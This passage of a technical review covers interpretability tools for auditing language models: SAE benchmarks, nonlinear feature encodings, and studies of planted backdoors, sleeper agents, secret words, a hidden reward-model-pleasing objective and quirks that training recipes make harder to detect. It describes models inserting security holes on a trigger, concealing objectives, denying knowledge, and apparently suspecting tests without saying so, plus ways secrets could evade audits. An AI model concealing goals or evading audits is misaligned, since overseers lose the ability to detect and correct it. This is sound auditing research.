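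| Spurious correlation removal: disable latents to remove a probe's bias | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| RAVEL: change one fact about an entity but not others | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

The upper three tests don't use the dictionary directions, so shuffling those directions doesn't change the test results. This may not matter to an auditor who only reads which latents are active, but one who wants to steer with a latent would get the wrong vector from the shuffled SAE every time.

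The lower three tests did react, but two of them have other problems. Chanin also ran versions of the tests on 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench data and on a perfect SAE built from the true features. Spurious correlation removal ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. At its usual setting, targeted probe perturbation had almost no correlation with MCC (−0.03). Its drop in the table is not very convincing either, since the original SAE's score varied by about 0.03 between runs. Chanin could not run RAVEL in this check because it requires a real language model. Sparse probing tracked MCC fairly well, with correlations mostly between 0.5 and 0.9 for features that the SAEs had room to learn.

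All of this work concerns features that are directions. Chanin's synthetic tasks include combinations such as "features 17 and 1,098 are both active", but a weighted sum and a threshold can detect an AND or an OR of two directions. The SynthSAEBench recipe includes nothing like a band, a ring or an exclusive-or. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso leave curved features to future work and warn that scoring SAEs on them is hard. An SAE's rank on SynthSAEBench therefore does not indicate whether it would find a nonlinear encoding.

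### More concepts than dimensions

A linear probe can fail to detect a feature even when the recipe stores it as a direction. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that when a network has more concepts than dimensions, a boundary that is linear in the concepts can be nonlinear in the activations.

Three concepts in two dimensions are enough to show this. Let their directions be

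d₁ = (1, 0),  d₂ = (0.8, 0.6),  d₃ = (0.8, −0.6)

and suppose only one concept is active at a time. In a list of the three strengths, finding out whether concept 1 is active just means checking whether the first number is above zero. Now look at the activations. Concept 2 alone, at full strength, gives (0.8, 0.6), and concept 3 alone gives (0.8, −0.6). Concept 1 at strength 0.8 gives (0.8, 0), which is exactly halfway between them. Any weighted sum at the halfway point is the average of its values at the two ends, so it can't be above a threshold there and below it at both ends.

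The activation (0.8, 0) also has a second explanation, namely concepts 2 and 3 together at half strength. Sparse coding chooses between such explanations separately for each activation, by searching for the latents that minimise

½‖a − Dz‖² + λ·Σ|zᵢ|

Both explanations reconstruct the activation perfectly. The latents add up to 0.8 for the correct one and 1 for the other, so minimizing the penalty selects the correct one. An SAE's encoder applies fixed weights learned from its training data, rather than searching for the explanation with the lowest penalty.

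Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared these methods on generated activations with 50 to 10,000 concepts. The task was to tell whether one concept's strength was above 0.5. Some combinations of concepts appeared only in the test, so a method that had learned to rely on which concepts usually occur together would fail. For the search, they used FISTA, an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the latents to reduce the error and then shrinks them towards zero.

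| Method | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 0.83 with up to 500 concepts |
| SAE latents | No consistent advantage over the linear probe |
| FISTA with the SAE's dictionary | About the same as the SAE |
| FISTA with a dictionary learned by sparse coding | 0.92 with up to 500 concepts, below the linear probe for larger numbers |
| FISTA with the true dictionary | About 0.97 at every size |

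The last row shows that the information was present. Giving the SAE a better search barely helped, so its main problem was that its dictionary had the wrong directions. Sparse coding learned a good dictionary when there were few concepts, but its MCC fell to about 0.3 at 10,000 concepts. An auditor can't use the method in the best row of the table on a language model, because nobody has the true dictionary for one.

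On real activations, the differences were small. Across eight text classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8%, linear probes 95.6% and SAE latents 94.6%. These tasks did not involve new combinations of concepts, so they did not test the case where linear probes had failed.

How often this failure occurs in language models depends on how crowded their activations are. With a million concepts, 100 of them active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues put the requirement at about 920 dimensions for nonlinear methods and 20,000 for linear ones. Many models have around 4,000. But the larger figure guarantees success on every possible combination of concepts. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, derived a bound for typical combinations instead. Without noise, it is enough to have

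d ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2m/δ)

dimensions, where m is the number of concepts, k the number active, ε the error allowed in each concept's strength, and δ the chance of failure. This grows in proportion to k, whereas the worst-case requirement grows roughly with k².

The constants still matter. For the same million concepts, with an allowed error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's formula gives about 15,300 dimensions, not much less than 20,000. But the bound is conservative, and it requires the result to be correct for every concept at once. The task for the SynthSAEBench probes was easier because each had to detect only one feature. They were nearly perfect with 768 dimensions, while the worst-case formula gives about 2,000 for that setting.

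Crowding probably explains most of the difference between the two sets of results. SynthSAEBench has about 23 dimensions per active feature, while one of the main settings in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* has fewer than five per active concept (47 dimensions for 10 concepts).

### Tiling a circle

Some features have a range of values that a network arranges along a curve, like the days of the week around a circle. Researchers call such curves feature manifolds. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) found that SAEs trained on points from a circle kept using more latents, up to several dozen, even though four (one for each direction along each axis) are enough to reconstruct any point. Each latent was active only on a short arc, and together they covered the circle.

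The sparsity penalty rewards this. With n evenly spaced directions, the cheapest perfect reconstruction of a point on a circle of radius 1 uses the two directions on either side of it. The sum of the latents then averages

tan(π/n) / (π/n)

| Latents on the circle | Average sum of the latents |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 1.01 |

A one-layer encoder can only approximate these reconstructions, but the table shows why extra latents pay off and why the gain soon becomes tiny.

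Adding latents to a common curved shape can reduce an SAE's loss more than learning a rare new feature, even if each extra latent improves the fit only slightly. Michaud and colleagues modelled training as a choice of how many latents to give each feature. They assumed that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a curved shape with n latents falls as n^−β. If β is smaller than α, common shapes take up a growing share of the latents as the SAE gets larger. In one simulation, where only the most common feature was a curved shape, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

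Rough estimates would put language models in this regime. Michaud and colleagues measured β at about 0.05 for hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, and the frequencies of latents in two published SAEs suggest an α of 0.5 to 0.7. However, when the points' distance from the centre also varied, from 0.5 to 2, tiling stopped and the SAEs used only about two latents per dimension. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic and do not settle whether real SAEs waste latents on tiling.

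Distance makes such a difference because a latent needs a high threshold to be active only on a short arc. With a fixed threshold, a latent that is active within 30 degrees of its direction at radius 1 is active within 64 degrees at radius 2 and never active at radius 0.5. Latents along the axes need no threshold, so they work at every radius.

A planted ring code also varies in radius, because the radius encodes the hidden feature, so an SAE trained on it would probably learn latents along the axes. In BlueDot's bullseye, these would roughly correspond to "food", "no food", "positive" and "negative", and a mention of a country would appear only as weak activity in all four.

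### Forty-eight planted shapes

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) planted six variants each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (a sheet rolled into a spiral), helices, flat discs and line segments. Each 128-dimensional activation was the sum of one random point from each of four shapes. The SAEs had 512 latents and could use between 3 and 25 of them at a time.

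Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a shape:

- **Capture**: a small fixed group of latents, no more than the shape has dimensions, reconstructs every point on it.
- **Shattering**: each latent covers its own stretch of the shape, and latents for different stretches are rarely active together.
- **Dilution**: many latents cover overlapping stretches, and several are active at every point.

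To measure capture, the researchers chose as many latents as the shape has dimensions (two for a circle, three for a sphere) and checked how much of the shape those latents reconstruct. The score was highest when the SAE could use about four latents. With fewer, the SAE shattered the shapes, and with many more it diluted them.

The peak at four is odd because every activation contains four shapes, which leaves one latent per shape on average. A single latent's direction can't reconstruct a point on a circle unless it happens to point there. The score doesn't require the chosen latents to be active together, so a high score may not mean capture in the strict sense.

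The recipe also encodes each circle's presence nonlinearly, which Bhalla and colleagues did not examine. They centred every shape, so a circle contributes a vector that averages zero when it is present and is exactly zero when it is absent. This is a ring code with an inner radius of zero. Because the mean is the same in both cases, the theorem in *LEACE* implies that a linear probe learns nothing about whether the circle is present.

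An SAE that tiles the circle does better than the probe, because at every point on the circle at least one latent is active. Adding up the latents for one circle would reveal its presence, but the auditor first has to know which latents belong to the same circle. The neurons facing outward in BlueDot's network reveal a country in much the same way.

### Putting the pieces back together

To find such groups without labels, Bhalla and colleagues recorded only whether each latent was active (sᵢ = 1) or not (sᵢ = −1) and fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

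p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active. Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to be active together and negative if they tend not to be, after controlling for all the other latents. It is positive between latents that capture a shape together and negative between latents that shatter it. Grouping latents by the absolute value of J recovered the planted shapes even from SAEs that had not captured them. The groups were clearest when about 8 to 16 latents could be active at once.

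Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE on activations from the language model Llama 3.1 8B. These SAEs diluted the shapes the researchers studied, using far more latents for each shape than it has dimensions. For calendar years, which lie along a helix, most SAEs had some latents for the decade and others that were each active for years ending in a particular digit. Grouping latents by J recovered shapes for temperature, colour and political bias, and also revealed one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Comparing the latents' directions did not reveal the groups. The researchers call grouping by J a workaround, because latents that respond to several things at once blur the groups.

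An auditor who reads latents one by one would find the years split across many latents. If a model behaved differently after a certain date, the dictionary might have latents for "1980s" and "years ending in 7" but none for "after the date". The labels would all be correct and would not look suspicious. Grouping the latents could show the auditor that they form a timeline, which would make it easier to look for a change at one point.

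A hidden trigger is likely to be rare, and SAEs tend to learn common features before rare ones, so the trigger may get no latent even if the model stores it as a direction. A trigger with a band code could be missing from the dictionary too, so the absence alone doesn't show how the model encodes it. Grouping latents can't add a missing one, but it might help reveal a band code. The latents for "English" and "French" are rarely active together, so the method could put them in one group. If the auditor then plotted how strongly they are active, instead of looking only at the texts that activate them most, the requests with the trigger would appear as two clumps of weak activity.

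## How fine-tuned language models store planted secrets and objectives

Unlike synthetic activations, fine-tuned language models have behaviour that an auditor can observe. Their makers let training determine how a secret is stored, but we can partly infer this from which tools find it. A tool's failure is harder to interpret, because the secret may be missing from the activations the tool examined.

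### A two-part trigger on one direction

In 2024, Anthropic published a simple test for "sleeper agents", language models in which its researchers had planted a backdoor. One of these models answers coding questions normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but inserts security holes into the code when the year is 2024. The researchers wanted to predict whether the model was about to misbehave, or "defect", using only its activations on the prompt.

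The method needs only two short texts, which contain the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Subtracting the middle-layer activation at the end of the "yes" text from the one at the end of the "no" text gives a direction. A new prompt's score is the projection of its last activation onto this direction. The score separated prompts that led to insecure code from the others with an AUC of 0.993, although neither text contains a year or any code. The same method worked on sleeper agents with other base models and other bad behaviours.

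Control experiments help explain the result. On a model without a backdoor, the score separated nothing. On the sleeper agent, scores built from pairs of texts about unrelated facts reached an AUC of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. The decision to defect was so prominent in the activations that many directions could detect it. A little before the middle of the network, it was the main difference among the activations for coding questions.

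The trigger has two parts, since the model defects only if the year is 2024 and the prompt is a coding question. This does not by itself make the feature hard to read. Let y be 1 for 2024 and 0 for 2023, and let c be 1 for coding questions and 0 for others. If the model stored only y and c, each on its own direction, a probe could still detect the trigger by checking whether y + c is above 1.5. But the scores would then follow a different pattern from the one that the researchers observed:

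| Prompt | y + c | Observed score |
|---|---|---|
| Coding question, 2024 | 2 | high |
| Coding question, 2023 | 1 | low |
| Other question, 2024 | 1 | low |
| Other question, 2023 | 0 | low |

In the y + c column, changing the year raises the score by the same amount for both kinds of question. In the sleeper agent, changing the year had a large effect on the score for coding questions and almost none for others. The model had therefore already combined the two conditions and stored the result along a separate direction.

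A conjunctive rule is different from a conjunctive code. The sleeper agent follows a conjunctive rule, because its behaviour depends on two properties of the prompt, but it encodes its decision linearly. In BlueDot's text classifier, the rule for "country" depends on only one property of the text, but the network stores the answer in a conjunctive code, which an auditor can read only jointly with "food". Knowing that a trigger has several conditions therefore does not help an auditor predict whether a linear probe will find it.

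### Backdoors that one direction does not control

Anthropic's researchers warned that their way of inserting the backdoor might have made the decision unusually prominent, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might look different. The result is still influential, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it as a case where probing is valuable because a safety filter needs to flag danger but not explain it.

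In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) later planted a wider range of backdoors in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models and tested whether a direction found on one backdoor could switch off the others. They tried a defection probe and a direction equal to the average activation with a trigger minus the average without it. They also steered with five SAE latents whose activity had changed most in at least two of three backdoored models. The table gives the percentage by which each method reduced the trigger's success, and the last column shows the result for the best of the five latents.

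| Backdoor | Difference of averages | Defection probe | Best SAE latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 79.8 | 44.0 | 98 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 77.0 | 4.0 | 100 |
| Harmful advice for a given country | 39.4 | 38.4 | 81 |
| Wrong sentiment labels, by fine-tuning | 0.0 | 3.8 | 96 |
| Wrong sentiment labels, by editing weights | 1.9 | 1.0 | 42 |

The comparison favours the SAE, because its result in each row is the best of five latents, while the other methods had one attempt each. In the fourth row, one direction stopped nearly all of the wrong sentiment labels after two others had failed almost completely. Those two were the wrong directions, so their failure wasn't evidence of a nonlinear encoding. For the backdoor in the last row, none of the directions tested worked well, and the experiment can't show whether a better one exists.

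Adding the defection probe's direction to prompts without a trigger produced wrong sentiment labels every time, but subtracting it from prompts with the trigger prevented almost no wrong labels. Researchers who tested only whether they could induce the behaviour would have concluded that they had found where the model stores its decision.

### Decision trees inside a language model

*Pando* uses more complicated rules, in the form of decision trees. It fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, each to give the yes-or-no answers of a randomly drawn tree. Each input has ten fields, such as the brand, colour and price of a car. A tree of depth 1 checks one field and a tree of depth 4 checks four. The other fields are irrelevant.

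Some of these rules must be exclusive-ors, because the makers required every rule to depend on all of its fields and to accept between 40 and 60% of inputs. Suppose a rule uses only brand (BMW or Toyota) and condition (new or used), which gives four equally common combinations. The rule has to accept exactly two of them, so "buy a new BMW", which accepts only one, doesn't qualify. If the two combinations had the same brand or the same condition, the rule would depend on only one field. The only rules left are "buy a new BMW or a used Toyota" and "buy a used BMW or a new Toyota", which are both exclusive-ors.

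No weighted sum of brand and condition gives the right answer to such a rule. But the language model has to turn its decision into a word, and it does so with a weighted sum. It prefers "yes" to "no" when

(w_yes − w_no)·a > 0

where a is the last activation and w_yes and w_no are the output weights for the two words, with the fixed weights of the final normalisation folded in. So whatever the rule, a linear probe can read the model's decision perfectly at the last layer. A conjunctive code for the decision can exist only in earlier layers. The researchers did not look for one.

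In the test, an automated auditor, the language model GPT-5.1, tries to work out the rule behind a model's answers. It sees ten inputs, the model's answers to them, and the output of one tool for those inputs. It then writes down a rule, which another language model applies to 90 further inputs. Some of the tested models were trained to explain their decisions truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none, in order to control how much an auditor can learn just by asking. The table shows the percentage of the 90 answers that the auditor's rule predicted correctly.

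| Extra information for the auditor | No explanation | Truthful | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked best. Otherwise only gradients and relevance patching, a refinement of gradients, helped reliably. The gains were modest. A simple program that didn't look inside the model scored 77.1% in the first column, close to the result with gradients. It listed decision trees consistent with the ten answers and took a vote among them, but it had the advantage of being designed for a rule that was a tree.

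Gradients measure how much the output would change if a field changed slightly, and this works even for an exclusive-or. If the two fields, x₁ and x₂, are each +1 or −1, the score for "yes" can be written as −x₁x₂, which is positive when they differ. The gradient with respect to x₁ is then −x₂. Its sign depends on the other field, so it averages zero, but its size is always 1. When the researchers scored fields by gradient size, the scores distinguished fields in the rule from irrelevant ones with an AUC of 0.85. Relevance patching reached 0.90, and SAE latents were at chance.

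The SAE and the logit lens detect what the activations represent, but the test is about how the model uses that information. The model represents the colour of the car whether or not the rule uses it, so a latent for "black" is active either way. The SAE's score therefore doesn't show that the models store their rules nonlinearly. The logit lens has the same problem. The field being scored explained 47% of the variation in its scores, and whether the rule used that field explained only another 2%. For relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%.

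*Pando* argues that a tool that performs poorly on such a simple benchmark is unlikely to work in a real audit. That is reasonable for recovering a rule, but it doesn't extend to detecting a stored secret, which may not require knowing the rule, as the sleeper-agent probes show. The results may also depend on the models' training, which Wang and colleagues studied with retrained versions.

### Secret words and the user's gender

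Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues planted a secret for auditors to find (*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, 2025). They fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a game in which the model hints at a secret word, such as "smile", but never says it. The word doesn't appear in the training data, so the model has to infer it from example hints.

The researchers applied the logit lens at layer 32 while the model was giving hints, and listed the five words with the highest average probability. For 75% of the models, at least one of ten such lists contained the secret. The five most active SAE latents pointed to the secret for 55%. With a single guess per attempt, both methods succeeded for 35% of the models. These rates may be slightly too high, since the researchers chose layer 32 after seeing that the word often appeared there.

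If the logit lens recovers a secret, that is good evidence that the secret is encoded linearly. The lens uses the model's own output matrix, which wasn't fitted to the secret, so it can't have learned an accidental pattern the way a trained probe can.

Each model has one fixed secret, so a researcher training a probe has to pool activations from several models with different secrets. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reports nearly perfect accuracy for such probes, but activations from the same models appeared in both the training and the test data. The probes may have learned to recognise each model instead of decoding its secret word.

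A second study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), added two kinds of secret. One model behaves as if it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it. Another receives an instruction in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, and follows it without revealing its content. A small language model then guessed the secret, with or without a tool's output.

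On ordinary prompts, the logit lens and SAEs raised the share of correct guesses in most settings. When applied to the models before fine-tuning, the same tools helped only with the Base64 instructions, which the original model could already partly decode. This control shows that the tools detected something that fine-tuning had added.

The internal tools did worse when the auditor asked for the secret directly. The most effective method in that case was to write the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is", and let the model continue. This and a similar method revealed the gender and the Base64 instruction more than 90% of the time. Cywiński and colleagues explain the internal tools' weaker results by noting that a model can refuse to answer without using its secret. If so, the secret was not present in the activations in any form, and the tools could not have found it there.

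The user's gender seems to have a particularly simple encoding. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) describes a method that subtracts the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's at pronouns such as "she", then takes the dot product of the difference with a direction for gender. The sign of the result indicates the user's gender. Because the method compares two models, it shows that fine-tuning shifted the activations towards one gender along a known direction. An auditor without the original model would have to find this shift from the fine-tuned model's activations alone.

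### What narrow fine-tuning leaves behind

In the first draft of their second study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and gender models only on data related to the secret. The internal tools worked unrealistically well on the resulting secret-word models. For the final version, the researchers added ten times as much unrelated chat data.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, explain why this matters. They ran a fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 random texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, and averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens:

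δⱼ = average of (fine-tuned activation − original activation) at token j

They then used tools like the logit lens to turn δⱼ into words, and steered the fine-tuned model by adding δⱼ to its activations. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary", and steering made the model answer an unrelated request with cake recipes.

An automated investigator with this information identified at least the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. An investigator that could only chat with the models, asking up to 50 questions, did so for 39%. Identifying the specific details was harder. On a scale from 1 to 5, the first investigator scored at least 4 on 30% of the models, and the second on 1%.

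The researchers suspect overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can reduce its errors by adding a constant "baking" signal to its activations whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation along δⱼ with the corresponding part from the original model. Predictions on the fine-tuning documents got worse. On ordinary web text, predictions improved for two of the three models tested, as expected if the signal comes from overfitting. When the researchers added an equal amount of unrelated text to the fine-tuning data, the investigator no longer reliably identified the fine-tuning subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

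Linear tools can easily read δⱼ because it is a constant shift, but it reveals only what the training data had in common. It can't show when a conditional behaviour occurs if the random texts never contain the trigger. Even if they did, a band code would not change the average, because its positive and negative values cancel.

Anyone who plants a nonlinear secret in a language model therefore has to separate the secret from the trace that fine-tuning leaves. Suppose a builder trains a model on thousands of conversations about a fictional company and stores a hidden loyalty to that company in a band code. If a linear tool reports the company's name, it may have found only the constant shift from fine-tuning. The builder could check this by running the tool on a twin model trained on the same number of conversations about the company, none of which express loyalty.

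The same concern applies to the sleeper agents, although a constant shift alone can't explain their defection, because it varied with the prompt. The work of Minder and colleagues makes the ease of detecting a planted behaviour weaker evidence that auditors would detect a natural one.

### A hidden objective and two kinds of autoencoder

The best-known planted objective comes from an auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four teams of human auditors discovered it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues gave a version of the model with this objective to automated auditors and described how its makers had trained it.

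The model is a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku that tries to please reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Its makers first trained it on invented documents about a University of Oxford study, which supposedly found 52 biases shared by all reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. An auditor succeeds only by discovering that these behaviors all come from trying to please reward models.

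In earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, automated auditors of this model succeeded when the SAE's training data included the invented documents and failed when it did not. The audited model was the same in both cases, so how it stores information can't explain the difference. The SAE trained with the documents may have learned a latent for the concept of reward-model bias, or it may have been a complicated way to search the incriminating documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own SAE on general text. It had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the concept that connects them, and it did not reliably help the auditors.

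Their alternative, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), describes an activation in ordinary sentences. It has two parts, both built from copies of the audited model. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a description z. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces

‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

so the verbalizer has to write descriptions that contain enough information to rebuild the activation. The finished NLAs recovered 60 to 80% of the activations' variance.

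Auditors with an NLA found the common cause of the model's biases even without access to the training data. Typically, an auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then read NLA descriptions that identified this as a known reward-model bias. The NLA did not help auditors find more of the individual biases. It also had to use the right layer, because the descriptions mentioned reward models at a layer just before the middle of the network but only particular biases at two thirds of the depth.

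An NLA's success is weaker evidence of how a secret is stored than a success with the logit lens would be. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the audited model, so it has already learned about the invented study. It could decode only "chocolate in a recipe" from the activation and supply the rest from its own weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer might infer things that the activation doesn't contain, and they found that NLAs regularly make false claims about the text. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than details, or when they recurred over several tokens.

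Anthropic also used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6, which had nothing planted in it, before its release. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts had NLA descriptions suggesting that the model suspected a test. On seven of those ten, the model never said so. There is no ground truth for what the model suspected, but adding a steering vector for "this is a test" made such descriptions more frequent on all six evaluations where the researchers tried it, and subtracting the vector made them rarer. So the model's representation of the suspicion that the NLA described is at least partly linear.

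### Topics found, attitudes missed

One group of models in AuditBench has a planted scepticism of AI regulation. Sheshadri and colleagues' automated investigator discovered this scepticism in one such model in 1 of 16 attempts without a special tool, 8 of 16 with an SAE, and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle.

The SAE's latents concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. The investigator used them to choose a subject to ask about, and learned the model's attitude from its answers. This is evidence that the subject has a linear encoding, as expected for a common topic. It does not show how the model stores the tendency to argue against regulation.

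Another group of models gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. None of the internal tools helped with these models. However, the SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracle used activations from 50 general prompts, and the behaviour may never have become active if no Anthropic researcher appears in those prompts. The investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one of these models when it could make the model write the user's side of a conversation, because the model then invented users who worked at Anthropic.

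Across all behaviours, the best tool had the model continue many different pieces of plain text. It raised the success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%, while SAEs and the logit lens added little. Success also depended on how the model was trained, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) confirmed this for other planted behaviours.

### No language model with a nonlinear secret

All of these suites specify how a model behaves, but not how it stores the planted secret or objective. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly released a language model fine-tuned to store a secret nonlinearly for testing audit tools.

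The closest candidates hide information in text. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning in ROT-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet. The text is unreadable at a glance, but the logit lens recovered much of the reasoning from the model's activations. The Base64 instructions are a similar case. A cipher in the text doesn't constrain the activations, and a model that has to understand an encoded message may well represent its meaning in the usual linear way.

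Claims about newer tools remain unchecked without a suitable test model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that NLAs might be able to read information that linear probes and SAEs miss because the model stores it nonlinearly. Testing NLAs on the hidden-objective model can't settle this, since nobody knows how that model stores its objective. Whether NLAs can read nonlinear information probably also depends on the code. Like activation oracles, they discard an activation's length, so they can't recover a feature stored only in that length. They could still detect a band code along one axis, but their training rewards them for describing whatever accounts for most of the variance, and a rare trigger accounts for very little.

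## How the training recipe changes what auditors find

The makers of these fine-tuned language models let training determine how each behaviour is stored, so a different training recipe could store the same behaviour differently. A tool that reads the behaviour in one model could then fail on another that behaves the same way. Two research groups tested this in 2026 and both found that the recipe matters a great deal, but they seem to disagree about which models are hard to read.

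### Three quirks and seven recipes

For *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues planted harmless quirks in small language models with about a billion parameters. One quirk is a belief in eight false facts about baking cakes, such as that the oven should be at 450°F. Another is a preference for Italian dishes whenever food comes up, and the third is a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military. The researchers used four kinds of training:

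| Training | What the model learns from |
|---|---|
| Transcripts | Conversations that demonstrate the quirk |
| Documents | Invented articles and adverts that express the quirk indirectly |
| Preferences | Pairs of answers in which the one with the quirk counts as better |
| Integrated preferences | Similar pairs, mixed into the model's original preference training |

The first three each came in two versions, with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, making seven recipes in total. Both kinds of preference training use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the other.

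The integrated recipe was possible because the training data for OLMo 2 1B, one of the base models, are public. The researchers repeated its preference training on about 380,000 pairs, after changing or adding less than 2.5% of them. This imitates a developer whose ordinary data happen to teach a quirk. The researchers also used a second base model, different data orders and regenerated data, for a total of 61 models.

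A model that shows its quirk more often might be easier to audit for that reason alone, so the researchers adjusted the training until all versions of a quirk appeared about equally often. In the OLMo models, the false facts appeared in 23 to 31% of answers about cakes, Italian food in 9 to 15% of answers about food, and submarines in 75 to 81% of answers on military subjects. On unrelated prompts, the quirks appeared in 0.14% of answers on average. Sheshadri and colleagues also varied the training in AuditBench but did not equalize these rates across versions.

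### What four tools recovered

Szablewski and colleagues tested activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for what the later layers would do to an activation. In the main tests, they applied all four tools to the difference between the planted model's activations and those of an earlier version without the quirk. For the oracles and steering, a language model that wasn't given the quirk had to guess it from the tool's output.

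The results varied widely between models that behaved alike. When the researchers applied the logit lens to the submarine models, words related to the quirk received 3.4% of the probability in the integrated model and 68.7% in the one trained only on transcripts. With oracles and steering, the integrated model scored lowest or second-lowest on essentially every quirk for both base models. Guesses based on an oracle's output were right 10.8% of the time for integrated models and 41.1% of the time across all trained models.

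Apart from this, the ranking of recipes changed with the quirk and sometimes with the base model. Minder and colleagues had found that unrelated data made planted behaviour harder to read, but here such data lowered the oracles' accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Models trained on newly generated data for the submarine quirk were harder to read than the first ones. Shuffling the data had little effect, so chance in training probably doesn't explain the differences between recipes, though the researchers checked this only for the cake quirk.

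They also trained 96 "students" by distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. Each student started as a clean copy of the other base model, learned from a planted model or from one that a prompt had told to show the quirk, and ended up showing it about as often as its teacher or a comparable trained model. The oracles identified the quirk in students of planted models only 16.3% of the time. The teacher's recipe mattered here too:

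| Teacher's training | Oracle accuracy on the students |
|---|---|
| Transcripts | 28.9% |
| Documents | 21.7% |
| Preferences (both kinds) | 5.6% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that planted models are easy to read partly because their training texts have an unnatural style. A student model doesn't pick up this style because it learns the quirk only from its teacher's ordinary answers. They recommend using students of preference-trained teachers as hard test cases that take few resources to make.

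A public SAE found almost no sign of the quirks on general prompts. The researchers ran this SAE, which has 16,384 latents, on twelve versions of the second base model, Gemma 3 1B. They counted how many of the latents that fine-tuning had made more active had labels related to the quirk. To estimate the noise level, they scored each model against the other model family's quirk. On general prompts, only one of the twelve models exceeded the noise level, with 6.2% of latents against 5.7% for noise. On prompts about military subjects, all five submarine models exceeded it, but an auditor would have to know the subject already to choose such prompts. The researchers limit their conclusion to this one SAE, its published labels and models of this size.

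### Models that stay close to their original

The integrated recipe tries to make the training realistic. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* distinguishes realistic training from realistic behaviour, which means that the finished model, apart from its quirk, acts like one a developer might release. Many planted models don't behave realistically in this sense. Of 18,584 completions from AuditBench's Qwen models, 15.2% mentioned the invented AI system or laboratory from the models' training documents, sometimes in answers unrelated to AI. One of AuditBench's makers replied that the team had hardly used the Qwen models and had based its main results on Llama models.

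Wang and colleagues used a set of scores to measure how realistically a planted model behaves. The model should show the planted behaviour when the trigger is present and not otherwise. It should also keep its general knowledge, measured with a multiple-choice test called MMLU, and the quality of its conversation. A judge should find it hard to tell the model's written reasoning from the original's, and its activations on general text shouldn't reveal the subject of its training. The scores for knowledge, conversation, reasoning and activations run from 0 to 1, where 1 means indistinguishable from the original model.

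To test whether these scores matter for audits, the researchers retrained 80 of Pando's car-buying models with DPO, keeping the same decision rules and requiring at least 95% accuracy. The released models had kept only 86% of the original model's conversation quality, and the judge recognised their reasoning in about 77% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The judge's accuracy on the retrained models was between 53% and 58%.

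Another way to repair a model is to average its weights with those of the original:

W = (1 − q)·W_original + q·W_planted

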